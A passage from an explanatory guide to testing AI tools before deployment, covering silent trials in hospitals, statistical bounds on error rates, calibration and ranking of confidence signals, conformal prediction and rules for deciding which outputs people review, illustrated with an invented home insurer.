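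McCradden would like silent trials to become mandatory. The case for this is fairly strong, given how easily the Toronto team discovered a complete failure. But without agreement on what a trial must include, the rule might achieve little, because a hospital could comply by running a tool for a few weeks and reporting an AUC without checking individual answers.

### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

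A silent trial can also help an organisation choose a tool's settings. Seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester did this with Annalise Enterprise CXR, software that looks for up to 124 findings on a chest X-ray, such as a mass or fluid around the lungs. None of the findings is "cancer", so each site has to decide which ones should move an X-ray up the queue for a radiologist to read. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the trusts decided. Its authors include staff of the vendor and of the company whose platform ran the software.

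The software ran silently on 13,802 consecutive X-rays that GPs had requested in June and July 2024. This showed how often each finding occurs in ordinary patients. It could not show how many cancers the software would catch, because only about 1% of such X-rays show a detectable lung cancer and two months is too short to learn who has one. The team therefore also ran the software on 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer. They compared how common each finding was in the two sets, and used a spreadsheet to see what different choices would do:

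| Findings that give an X-ray priority | Past cancers flagged | GP X-rays flagged | X-rays read per cancer found (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 18 most strongly linked to cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% | 12 |
| All 41 candidates | 97.3% | 37.9% | 39 |
| The 32 that clinicians selected | 95.9% | 21.6% | 23 |

The trusts chose the 32 findings. Using these instead of all 41 took about 2,250 X-rays out of the priority queue over the two months, but the software left 53 of the 1,282 past cancers unflagged instead of 35. A radiologist still reads unflagged X-rays, but later. Without the silent run, the trusts could only have guessed how many X-rays each choice would move to the front of the queue.

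The accuracy figures warrant more caution. Bramley and colleagues report that 99.95% of unflagged X-rays would be free of detectable lung cancer, but at a prevalence of 1%, software that flagged X-rays at random would score 99%. In all the past cancer cases, the original report had noted an abnormality, so the trial doesn't show whether the software catches cancers that radiologists overlook. The trusts also chose the findings and measured their performance on the same X-rays, which usually inflates the result. Bramley and colleagues acknowledge this and call the figures "calibration rather than independent validation". A fresh set of cases, like the third set in Toronto, would have given a fairer estimate.

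### How many cases are enough

A tool that makes no errors in a silent trial could still have a true error rate above zero, because the trial may have been too small to include an error. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. Any higher error rate would produce at least one error in more than 95% of such trials.

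Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
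|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A vendor who cites 250 cases without an error as proof that a tool is nearly perfect has ruled out little more than error rates above 1.2%. An organisation that needs an error rate below one in 1,000 has to test about 3,000 cases without finding an error.

The bound is an upper limit on the error rate, and the best estimate is usually lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the bound as a cautious estimate in later calculations can mislead. An insurer whose adjusters make errors on 6% of claims might test a tool on 50 claims, find no errors and use the 6% bound as the tool's error rate in its cost forecast. It would then conclude that the tool is no better than its adjusters, even though the test was encouraging. Winkler and colleagues recommend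 combining the test result with whatever else is known about the error rate.

Most trials do find errors. The organisation then wants to know the lowest true reliability that the result leaves plausible. A common approximation starts from the share of cases the tool got right, *r*, and subtracts a margin for chance:

lower bound = *r* − 1.645 × √(*r* × (1 − *r*) / *n*)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much *r* would typically vary between trials of the same size. The multiplier 1.645 makes this a one-sided 95% bound, so if many organisations ran such trials, the true reliability would be above the calculated bound in about 95% of them.

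This formula fails when errors are very rare. If the tool gets every case right, the formula gives a margin of zero, however few cases there were. The same problem affects the Toronto team's results by group. They report that the retrained model caught 100% of blocked kidneys in girls, with a range from 100% to 100%, but the third set contained only six such scans. By an exact calculation, the model could miss up to 39% of such cases and still have a 5% chance of catching all six. For children with swelling on both sides, the 100% figure comes from a single scan.

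Trials also need to be larger when a tool's accuracy is close to the target. To show with 95% confidence that a tool is right more than 95% of the time, an organisation needs about 330 cases if the tool gets 97% of them right, but about 1,300 if it gets 96% right.

### The invented insurer's 600 claims

In the invented example, the home insurer runs its water-damage tool on 600 new claims, while adjusters decide the claims as usual without seeing the tool's recommendations. The two senior adjusters then grade the claims as they did before, except that this time they don't see the recommendations either.

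The tool gets 528 of the 600 claims right, or 88%. The standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 600), about 1.3 percentage points, so the one-sided lower and upper bounds are about 85.8% and 90.2%. Even the upper bound is well below the insurer's 95% target and its adjusters' current 94%. The tool can't run alone on these claims, and testing more of them would almost certainly not change that.

The trial continues despite this result, because the insurer set its 95% target for adjusters and the tool working together. But the result does settle whether the tool can be used without adjusters, a question that might otherwise have come up when the claims department was short of staff.

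Suppose the insurer also breaks the result down by type of home. The tool gets 432 of 480 claims from houses right (90%), but only 96 of 120 from apartments (80%), where water often comes from somebody else's home. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance in a single comparison planned in advance. But an insurer that compares dozens of groups afterwards will probably find a few that look bad by luck, so it should choose the groups beforehand and check any unexpected gap on new claims.

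### How a silent trial can mislead

The reference answers may themselves be wrong. In the invented example, if the senior adjusters misjudge 2% of claims and their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, the tool's true reliability is about 89.6%, slightly better than it looked. For the tool to be right 95% of the time, the senior adjusters would have to be wrong on about 8% of claims, more often than ordinary adjusters are. The insurer's conclusion is therefore fairly safe. Overestimating the tool's reliability is more dangerous. If the tool learned from the insurer's past decisions, it may repeat the senior adjusters' mistakes, and each shared mistake would count as a correct answer.

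Sometimes the reference answer measures something slightly different from the truth. The Toronto team counted a kidney as blocked if the child eventually had surgery, but the decision to operate also depends on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

In other cases, the correct answer is known only for some patients. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms, which are cheap and common. Confirming the disease takes an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart that costs about 20 times as much. If a hospital scores the model only on patients who had both tests, the results will mostly cover patients whom doctors already suspected of having the disease. The disease is likely to be more common among them, so a larger share of the model's alarms will be right than if it ran on everyone. The hospital could correct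 for this by offering the scan to a random sample of patients who had only the electrocardiogram.

A trial can easily miss rare but severe errors. If the invented tool makes a disastrous recommendation once in 1,000 claims, a trial of 600 claims has a 55% chance of including none. The insurer can collect severe cases from its files and run the tool on them, much as the Manchester trusts did with past cancers. That shows how the tool handles such cases, though not how often they occur. Checks on a sample of decisions after launch will have to catch some of the errors the trial missed.

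Repeated cases from one person make a trial look larger than it is. The first Toronto trial had 523 kidney scans, but they came from 150 children, and the analysis treated each scan as independent. If the model misreads one scan of a child's kidney, it may well misread the next one for the same reason. In the extreme case, where the model gets either all of a child's scans right or all of them wrong, the trial has only 150 independent cases. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a silent test with 31,824 assessments, but these came from 884 clinical notes, each assessed 36 times. When each note was counted as a whole, the system's severity grading matched the human reviewer's in only 62% of notes. An insurer faces the same problem when one burst pipe leads to a dozen claims from the same building. The simplest remedy is to count one case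 per person or event, or to use a statistical method that accounts for the grouping.

Finally, the tool may have data in the test that it would not yet have in live use. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) warns that a model that relies on the results of medical investigations may lack them before a doctor has suspected the disease or ordered a test. A silent trial reveals this problem only if the tool runs when staff would need its answer. Suppose the invented insurer runs its tool each weekend on that week's claims. By then most files contain a repair estimate, but in live use the adjuster may want a recommendation on the first day of a claim, before any builder has visited. The insurer should run the tool on that first day and record exactly what information the tool had.

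### What people will do with the output

A silent trial can't show how people will behave once they see the tool's output. In the invented example, the adjusters alone are right on 94% of claims and the tool on 88%. If the adjusters accept every recommendation, the combined result will be 88%, worse than having no tool. If they somehow always side with whichever is right, the only remaining errors will be claims that both get wrong. That would be about four of the 600 claims if the adjusters' errors are unrelated to the tool's, for a combined reliability of over 99%.

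The insurer can check that upper figure by counting how many of the 600 claims the adjusters and the tool, deciding independently, both got wrong. If there were 40, even perfect use of the tool would leave the insurer short of its 95% target, and it could stop there. If there were four, the target would be achievable, but the insurer couldn't tell from the silent trial whether real adjusters would come close to it.

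To find that out, the insurer has to show the output to people. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends limited rollouts with careful monitoring and stopping criteria set in advance. The invented insurer could begin with a few adjusters and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who still work without the tool. High agreement between adjusters and the tool would not be enough to call the rollout a success, because agreement may mean that people rely on the tool appropriately or too much, according to *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*.

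## Testing whether the tool's confidence can be trusted

The invented insurer's tool got 72 of 600 claims wrong in its silent trial. If nothing sets those 72 apart, adjusters have to check all 600 to find them. Many tools give each output a number that is supposed to show how likely the output is to be right. A good confidence signal would let adjusters concentrate on the doubtful claims. The signal can be wrong too, so an organisation has to test it on its own cases. It doesn't need a new trial if it stored the signal with each recommendation.

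In the invented example, the tool gives a confidence with every recommendation. The insurer sorts the 600 claims into three bands, which it chose before the grading:

| Confidence band | Claims | Average confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (95% or more) | 360 | 98% | 350 | 10 | 97% |
| Middle (80–94%) | 150 | 90% | 120 | 30 | 80% |
| Low (below 80%) | 90 | 74% | 58 | 32 | 64% |
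| All | 600 | 92% | 528 | 72 | 88% |

The middle and low bands contain 62 of the 72 errors, so adjusters would come across 86% of the errors by checking the 240 claims in those bands. If they checked 240 claims at random, they would come across about 29 errors, and the 360 unchecked claims would contain about 43 instead of 10. Even in the low band, though, the tool was right on almost two thirds of the claims, so low confidence doesn't mean that it is wrong.

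### Where confidence signals come from and how they fail

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "pay now" and "investigate further". It computes a score for each category and converts the scores into numbers that add up to 100%. These numbers look like probabilities, but the conversion doesn't ensure that they match how often the classifier is right.

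A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the answer is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 2,816 English medical exam questions. On 69% of the questions, the model gave its answer a probability above 99%, but only 66% of those answers were right. Token probabilities are also harder to interpret for a long answer, where they partly reflect the choice of words. Some vendors don't provide them.

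A simpler method is to ask the language model how confident it is. The reply is more generated text, as *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out, and the model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right. The numbers tend to be high and repetitive. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, and one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used only five different confidence values. Some models also give replies from which software can't extract a number, which *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) treats as a separate problem from overconfidence.

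Another option is to put the same question to the model several times and count how often the answers agree. If nine of ten answers are "pay now", the confidence is 90%. This catches answers that vary by chance, but a tool that misreads a policy clause the same way every time will still show 100% confidence. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, a study of epilepsy cases, found that a prompting method based on repeated answers raised the models' average confidence by 35% compared with a plain question, but high confidence still did not guarantee a correct answer. Repetition also multiplies the computing needed for each case.

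A second model can check the first one's work, and its objections then mark the doubtful cases. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 both to draft recommendations on 500 business insurance applications and to review them sceptically. After one round of criticism and revision, the share of correct recommendations rose from 92% to 96%. This single preprint tested whether criticism improves answers, not whether objections predict errors. Two copies of one model probably also share many blind spots, and the reviewer will not object to a mistake it would have made itself.

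A check that works differently from the model may do better. In *Grading the Graders* (2026), a hand-written rule flagged diagnoses that lacked the necessary laboratory results. It caught all three overconfident diagnoses in a set of fictional cases, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct. Three diagnoses are far too few to estimate how often such a rule would work, but adding one takes little effort.

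Finally, software can measure how much a new case differs from the cases on which the organisation tested the tool. A model can assign a high probability to an answer even when the case is unlike anything in its training data. Such a check might have flagged the Toronto hospital's new kidney scans, if it had compared the right features. But it can also flag a simple leak claim unnecessarily because the photograph is odd, and miss a claim that looks familiar but depends on one unusual clause.

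A related approach bases confidence on how experts decided similar cases. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) applied it to a model that sorts patients' drug histories into successive courses of treatment. In a simulation, reducing the remaining errors to 5% took 28% less physician review than when the model's stated confidence guided the review. The approach needs a stock of expert decisions, so it can't help much when a tool is first used.

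Some products combine several signals into one score. *Governing the Edge* (2026) describes an insurance system that gives three components fixed weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and passes a case to a person when the total is below 0.80. The formula doesn't guarantee that the system is right 80% of the time when the score is 0.80. Someone has to grade cases with that score to find out how often the system is right, and the reported run covered only 20 scenarios.

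### Calibration and ranking

A confidence signal is well calibrated if the stated confidence matches how often the outputs are right, so that outputs given 90% are right 90% of the time. It ranks well if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A signal can do one well and be useless at the other. If the invented tool, which is right 88% of the time, gave 88% to every claim, it would be perfectly calibrated overall but wouldn't help anyone find the errors. If it gave 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its ranking would be perfect, even though every claim given 98% would be wrong.

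An organisation that only wants to decide which cases to check first needs confidence scores that rank cases well. If it also wants to use the scores as probabilities, for example to predict how many errors it will miss or what they will cost, it needs them to be well calibrated too.

The table of three bands is a calibration table. To build one, the organisation groups cases with known answers by the tool's confidence, then compares the average confidence in each group with the share the tool got right. In the high band the two figures are nearly equal. The tool is overconfident by ten percentage points in the middle band and by nearly as much in the low band.

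A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap across the bands, weighted by the number of cases in each:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |share right in band *b* − average confidence in band *b*|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of cases in band *b* and *n* is the total. For the invented tool this gives 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.15 × 9.6, or about 4.4 percentage points.

The result depends on how the confidence values are divided into bands. If most values are close to 100%, some bands of equal width will be nearly empty. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) therefore also reports a version in which every band has the same number of cases.

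A good average can also hide large errors in opposite directions. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight language models on tasks such as approving loans and predicting whether hotel guests would cancel. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how readily it passed decisions to a person. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on one group of loan applications to 27 points too high on one group of online comments.

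Poor calibration is fairly easy to repair. The insurer can treat a confidence of 90% as 80%, because the tool was right 80% of the time in that band. Another method, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by one number. Mariya chose that number using half of the questions and tested it on the other half, where it removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error for two small models in two languages. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a more flexible correction cut the ECE of four models' stated confidence from 16–27 percentage points to about three or less.

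Repairing the ranking is much harder, because these corrections barely change the order of the cases. One of Mariya's models, Jais, had an ECE of only about four points after the correction, but mainly because its confidence on nearly every question was now close to its low overall accuracy. Its confidence was still not much better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A vendor who reports only a low calibration error may be selling a tool with the same problem.

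The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which was also used for the sepsis models. For confidence, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half.

The invented trial has 528 right answers and 72 wrong ones, which make 38,016 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer is in the higher band in 25,540 pairs, and both answers are in the same band in 8,956. Pairs in the same band count as half, so the AUC is (25,540 + 4,478) / 38,016, or about 0.79. Using the exact confidence values instead of bands would give a slightly different figure.

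### How the error rate changes with coverage

The AUC doesn't tell a manager how many errors to expect. For that, the organisation can rank its test cases from the most to the least confident and calculate the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. Coverage is the share of cases accepted without human review, and a curve of error rate against coverage shows what each level of automation would cost in errors. The three bands give three points on that curve:

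| Claims accepted without review | Coverage | Errors accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High band only | 60% | 10 | 2.8% |
| High and middle bands | 85% | 40 | 7.8% |
| All | 100% | 72 | 12% |

A useless signal would give a flat curve at 12%. A perfect signal would put all the errors last, so the curve would stay at zero up to 88% coverage.

These averages can make an extension look better than it is. Accepting the middle band as well raises the overall error rate from 2.8% to 7.8%, but the tool is wrong on one in five of the added claims, and the insurer should judge the middle band by that figure.

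Two tools with the same overall accuracy can differ in how accurate they are on the cases where they are most confident. Chatrath and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were right on 72.5% and 72.8% of clinical audits. On the half of the audits where each was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 79.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved only from 70.9% to 74.5%. Google's models also gave 100% confidence on up to 73% of the cases, so a hospital that wanted to accept only the safest half could not use confidence to choose among those cases.

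Sometimes a tool's confidence helps separate its right answers from its wrong ones, but little of the work can be automated. In Mariya's test, Qwen got 43.9% of the English questions wrong. Restricting it to the fifth of questions where it was most confident cut the error rate to 9.8%, but someone else would have to answer the other four fifths.

Even the most confident cases need human review. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tested a system that accepted 67% of its decisions and got 86% of those right. Some of the accepted decisions about security were wrong even though the system had given them exactly 100% confidence, so no threshold would have caught them. The invented insurer should read all ten errors in its high-confidence band, because ten small overpayments would matter much less than ten families left waiting.

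Chance also affects the figures. The insurer observed 97.2% in the high band, but the exact one-sided 95% lower bound is about 95.3%. The insurer fixed its bands in advance, but an organisation that picks its cut-off from the results needs to test it on fresh cases. Chatrath and colleagues used 375 audits to choose each cut-off and another 375 to test it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works even if the scores are badly calibrated. The hypothetical insurer could apply it using 99 graded claims that played no part in building the tool.

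1. For each claim, it takes the probability the tool gave to the correct recommendation and subtracts it from 1. A high result means the tool gave the correct recommendation little support.
2. It sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. In general, with *m* claims and an allowed error rate of α, it takes the one at position (*m* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
3. Suppose the 90th result is 0.70. For each new claim, the insurer keeps every recommendation with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70, or 30%.

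If the tool gives 85% to "pay now" and 15% to "investigate further", the set contains only "pay now". If it gives 60% and 40%, the set contains both, which shows that the tool can't rule out either option.

The guarantee assumes that the new claim is the same sort of claim as the other 99. If so, its result is equally likely to fall at any position among all 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Whenever it is, the set contains the correct recommendation. The 90% is an average over many possible samples of 99 claims. For any one sample, the true figure typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and grading more claims would reduce that difference.

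The 90% guarantee applies to all claims, including those that get both recommendations, so the single recommendations can be right less than 90% of the time. A set with both recommendations always contains the right one, so if 40% of new claims get both, all the errors fall on the other 60%. One in six of the single recommendations could then be wrong, and the guarantee would still hold.

A nearly useless model can also satisfy the guarantee. In all 24 of Mariya's tests, the sets contained the right answer almost exactly as often as promised. But with the 90% guarantee, Jais's sets on Arabic questions contained an average of 89% of the available options, when picking options at random would have required 90% to meet the same guarantee. Only 0.2% of those sets contained a single answer. An organisation should therefore ask how often the method gives one answer, and how often that answer is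 right.

The argument also assumes that future cases resemble the test cases. After a storm, the insurer might receive many claims with several kinds of damage at once, and the old 90% would no longer apply to them.

Even without any such change, the guarantee may fail for a subgroup. One in five of the invented claims comes from an apartment. If the sets contain the right recommendation for 93% of houses and 78% of apartments, the average is exactly 90%. The insurer has then kept its promise, even though the sets are much less reliable for apartment owners.

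Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, found a gap like this in practice. They used a related method to decide when a compressed language model, which needs less memory, could replace the full version. They tested eleven models on 2,500 decisions to accept or reject items extracted from patient records. Overall, the compressed models stayed within the 5% limit set for disagreement with the full model, but one disagreed with its full version on 17.4% of the decisions to reject. The limit concerned agreement with the full model, which may itself be wrong.

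Lazem and Teahan solved the problem by setting separate thresholds for acceptances and rejections. Three models then had to pass every rejection to the full version, two of them because there were too few rejections to set a threshold. The invented insurer could likewise set separate thresholds for houses and apartments, but it would need enough graded claims in each group. For a 99% guarantee, every claim in a group with fewer than 99 graded claims would get both recommendations.

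### Studies of language models' confidence

Studies that are now mainly of historical interest found severe overconfidence in older language models. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave 2,522 US medical licensing questions to nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Typical stated confidence was between 90% and 100%, and its AUC was 0.51 to 0.70, depending on the model. Token probabilities did much better, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.87. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok presented 88% of their worst errors with high confidence.

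Later models are better calibrated on exam questions. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 medical questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, at 6.0 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for GPT-5 and 12.7 for the older GPT-4o. Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration, since Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only the fifth best calibrated. The average error across the six models also varied by specialty, from 4.1 points for skin conditions to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, so a hospital department can't assume that a good overall figure applies to its own specialty.

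Exam questions have one right answer and contain all the necessary information, which is rarely true of a patient's record. The clinical audits that Chatrath and colleagues used are closer to real work. A system has to search a patient's record and decide, for example, whether the patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The 16 systems, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were right on 66% to 76% of the 375 audits used for this comparison. The AUC of their stated confidence was between 0.56 and 0.71. The more accurate systems were no better at giving their correct answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. None matched the invented tool's 0.79, so an insurer that uses a language model's stated confidence should probably expect a weaker signal than in this example.

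*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar weakness in five models, some of them very small. Their average stated confidence was between 83% and 95% and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. A rule that relied on confidence alone changed none of the models' decisions. Indicators of the state of the work did at least as well without the confidence as with it. A simple check for a missing document may therefore be more useful than the model's stated confidence.

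*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which stated confidence sometimes outperformed token probabilities. An organisation that can get both should therefore store both during its silent trial and compare their curves.

There is much less evidence on insurance. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 3,780 car, property and health claims that a language model had written from real policy rules. The models decided correctly whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, while human experts were right in about 97% of a sample. The best accuracy on individual rules was 95.5%, but no model got every rule right in more than 36.9% of claims. A claim involved about 23 rules on average, and 23 independent judgements that are each 95.5% likely to be right will all be right only about a third of the time. Confidence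 in each step is therefore a poor guide to confidence in the whole decision, so an insurer should test the confidence attached to the final decision.

A confidence signal helps only if it reaches the person or system making the decision. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) gives an example in which a doctor's office asks an insurer to approve care. With the model's full list of possible diagnoses and their probabilities, the calculated risk is 5.57% and the insurer approves the request. An ordinary request carries only diagnosis codes. In the example, the two coded diagnoses, gastroesophageal disease and musculoskeletal pain, account for 70% of the probability, and the insurer's system never receives the possible diagnoses that make up the other 30%.

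## Choosing which cases a person must review

Once an organisation has tested a tool and its confidence signal, it can decide which outputs people should check before they take effect. It can have people review every case, only the cases below a confidence threshold, certain types of case regardless of confidence, or a random sample. Most organisations will need to combine these methods.

### What speaks for each choice

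Reviewing every output makes sense at the start, when the organisation has little evidence about which ones it can trust. This approach needs no confidence signal, and a person has a chance to catch every error. But the tool then saves little work, and people who check hundreds of mostly correct outputs may stop looking closely. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, says continuous human oversight of everything AI agents do is impractical at scale. The guidance covers only agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps, but an insurer with thousands of claims a week has much the same problem.

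With a review threshold, people spend their time where errors are most common. In the invented insurer's trial, the 240 claims with confidence below 95% contained 62 of the 72 errors. But nobody sees the errors the tool makes with high confidence. The workload also varies. After a storm, the number of low-confidence claims might double just when adjusters are busiest, and a manager may be tempted to lower the threshold to clear the queue.

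A threshold also limits what the organisation can learn. If adjusters review only low-confidence claims, the insurer learns the right answer only for those. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies how a system can learn when to pass cases to people, describes such human feedback as delayed and selectively observed. If the invented tool became worse at the claims it was most confident about, the insurer might not notice until customers complained. Also reviewing a random sample of high-confidence claims would reveal the change sooner, though it would miss most individual errors.

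### Severe and irreversible outcomes

A confidence signal can indicate how likely an error is, but not how much harm it would do. In the invented trial, the tool was wrong on 2.8% of high-confidence claims. If a recommendation to "investigate further" has that chance of being wrong, and a wrongful delay would do $1,000 of harm, the expected harm is $28. If the family has nowhere else to stay and a delay would cost them $20,000, the expected harm is $560. Both claims would fall on the same side of a confidence threshold. The insurer kept families with nowhere else to stay out of its trial, and it should keep their claims with adjusters after launch too.

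Confidence is also hard to test on rare cases. Suppose 20 of the 360 high-confidence claims involved water near electrical wiring, and the tool got all 20 right. The true error rate on such claims could still be as high as 14%. The insurer could accept that uncertainty and rely on later checks if an error would be easy to reverse, but if an error could start a fire, the last chance to catch it is a review before the decision takes effect.

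IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, such as final decisions in healthcare or law, and for irreversible actions, such as deleting data or making payments. It also recommends approval when an agent behaves unusually, and suggests letting users require it for purchases above a certain amount. One of its examples is CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese company Tencent. CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires when the session ends.

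An organisation can also have a person review every case of a certain type because it lacks evidence about that type. For this reason, NICE requires a health professional to review DERM's result for every patient with black or brown skin.

Review by type has its own drawbacks. If half of all claims belong to the listed types, people must review at least that many, however good the tool becomes. The organisation also needs a reliable way to recognise each type. A claim's file includes the amount, but it may not show that someone in the home is seriously ill unless somebody asked. For riskier actions, IMDA prefers fixed rules in the surrounding software to written instructions for the model. An insurer could therefore program its payment system to block large payments until an adjuster approves them, which is safer than telling the tool to refer them.

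### The READY framework

READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, is a procedure for choosing a review rule and testing whether it achieves a target reliability. Chatrath and colleagues, who all list Scale AI as an affiliation, published it in September 2026. Scale AI's core business was supplying human feedback for training AI models, and it now also builds AI applications for other companies, as one of its managers told Software Engineering Daily (2026). According to Axios' *Scale AI CEO Jason Droege pushes "reliability" reality* (2026), the company wants to be known for deploying AI reliably, and Meta owns 49% of it. Scale AI therefore has a commercial interest in a framework that makes testing and human review look necessary. But the arithmetic is easy to check, and none of the 16 systems in the main study uses a Meta model.

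The procedure has four steps:

1. The organisation defines the task, what counts as success, the target reliability and the cost of a review.
2. It runs the tool on representative cases and stores each output, its confidence and whether it was right.
3. It splits the cases into two groups. Using only the development group, it calculates the reliability and cost of each possible review rule and picks the cheapest one that meets the target.
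4. It freezes that rule and tests it on the other group. The rule qualifies only if the lower bound on its reliability reaches the target.

The reliability of the tool and reviewers together is

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Here *c* is coverage and *a* is the share of accepted cases that were decided correctly. The reviewer success rate, *h*, is the share of reviewed cases that are decided correctly after review.

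The average cost per case is the cost of running the tool plus (1 − *c*) times the cost of one review. If all reviews cost the same, the cheapest rule is the one with the highest coverage that still meets the target. If some cases take much longer to review than others, the organisation has to add up the actual costs.

People review a case only after the tool has finished, so changing the threshold doesn't change the tool's output, and the organisation can test any number of thresholds on the stored results. This doesn't work if people step in halfway, for example to correct an agent's plan, because each correction changes what the agent does next. The organisation then has to run or simulate each review rule separately, which Chatrath and colleagues leave for future work.

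*R* is a weighted average of *a* and *h*, so it can never be higher than the better of the two. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows how restrictive this limit can be when reviewers decide in place of the tool. In its example, software uses a patient's vital signs, while an expert relies only on what the patient says. If neither alone does better than a coin toss, no rule for choosing between them can, but someone with both kinds of information might. Reviewers should therefore see the information the tool used, although seeing its recommendation may make them more likely to accept a wrong one.

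### A review rule for the invented insurer

The invented insurer can now compare four rules. It assumes that a review costs $20 and that its adjusters will succeed on 94% of reviewed claims, which is their present rate on all claims. The table also shows the results if they succeed on only 85%.

| Claims accepted without review | Coverage | Accepted claims that are right | *R* if *h* is 94% | *R* if *h* is 85% | Review cost per 1,000 claims |
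|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 94.0% | 85.0% | $20,000 |
| High band | 60% | 97.2% | 95.9% | 92.3% | $8,000 |
| High and middle bands | 85% | 92.2% | 92.4% | 91.1% | $3,000 |
| All | 100% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% | $0 |

The only option that meets the 95% target is to accept the tool's decisions on high-band claims and have adjusters review the rest, and it meets the target only if the adjusters do well. It is then more reliable than reviewing every claim, because the tool is right on 97.2% of high-band claims and the adjusters are assumed to be right on 94%.

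The insurer can also calculate the lowest reviewer success rate that would meet the target:

break-even *h* = (0.95 − 0.60 × 0.972) / 0.40 ≈ 91.7%

In the trial, this means at least 220 of the 240 reviewed claims must be decided correctly after review. The tool got 178 of them right on its own, so if adjusters left those decisions unchanged, they would have to correct at least 42 of its 62 errors. A manager can understand and check that requirement much more easily than a vague promise that "a human is in the loop".

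### Testing the rule on new claims

The insurer chose this rule because it did well on the first 600 claims, so it has to test the rule on 600 new ones. Adjusters review the low- and middle-band claims with the tool's recommendation visible. They also decide the high-band claims as usual, so that no untested recommendation takes effect, but the insurer scores those claims as if it had accepted the tool's answer. The senior adjusters then grade all 600 claims.

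Suppose the result is again 95.9%. The standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, so the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 94.6%. This is below the target, so the rule doesn't qualify.

With the same success rate, the insurer would need about 1,200 claims to raise the lower bound to 95%, or about 1,500 using an exact calculation, which is slightly stricter here. If the true reliability were 95.9%, a test of 1,200 claims would have only about an even chance of passing, because about half of such tests would produce a success rate below 95.9%. The insurer would need roughly 3,000 claims for a four-in-five chance.

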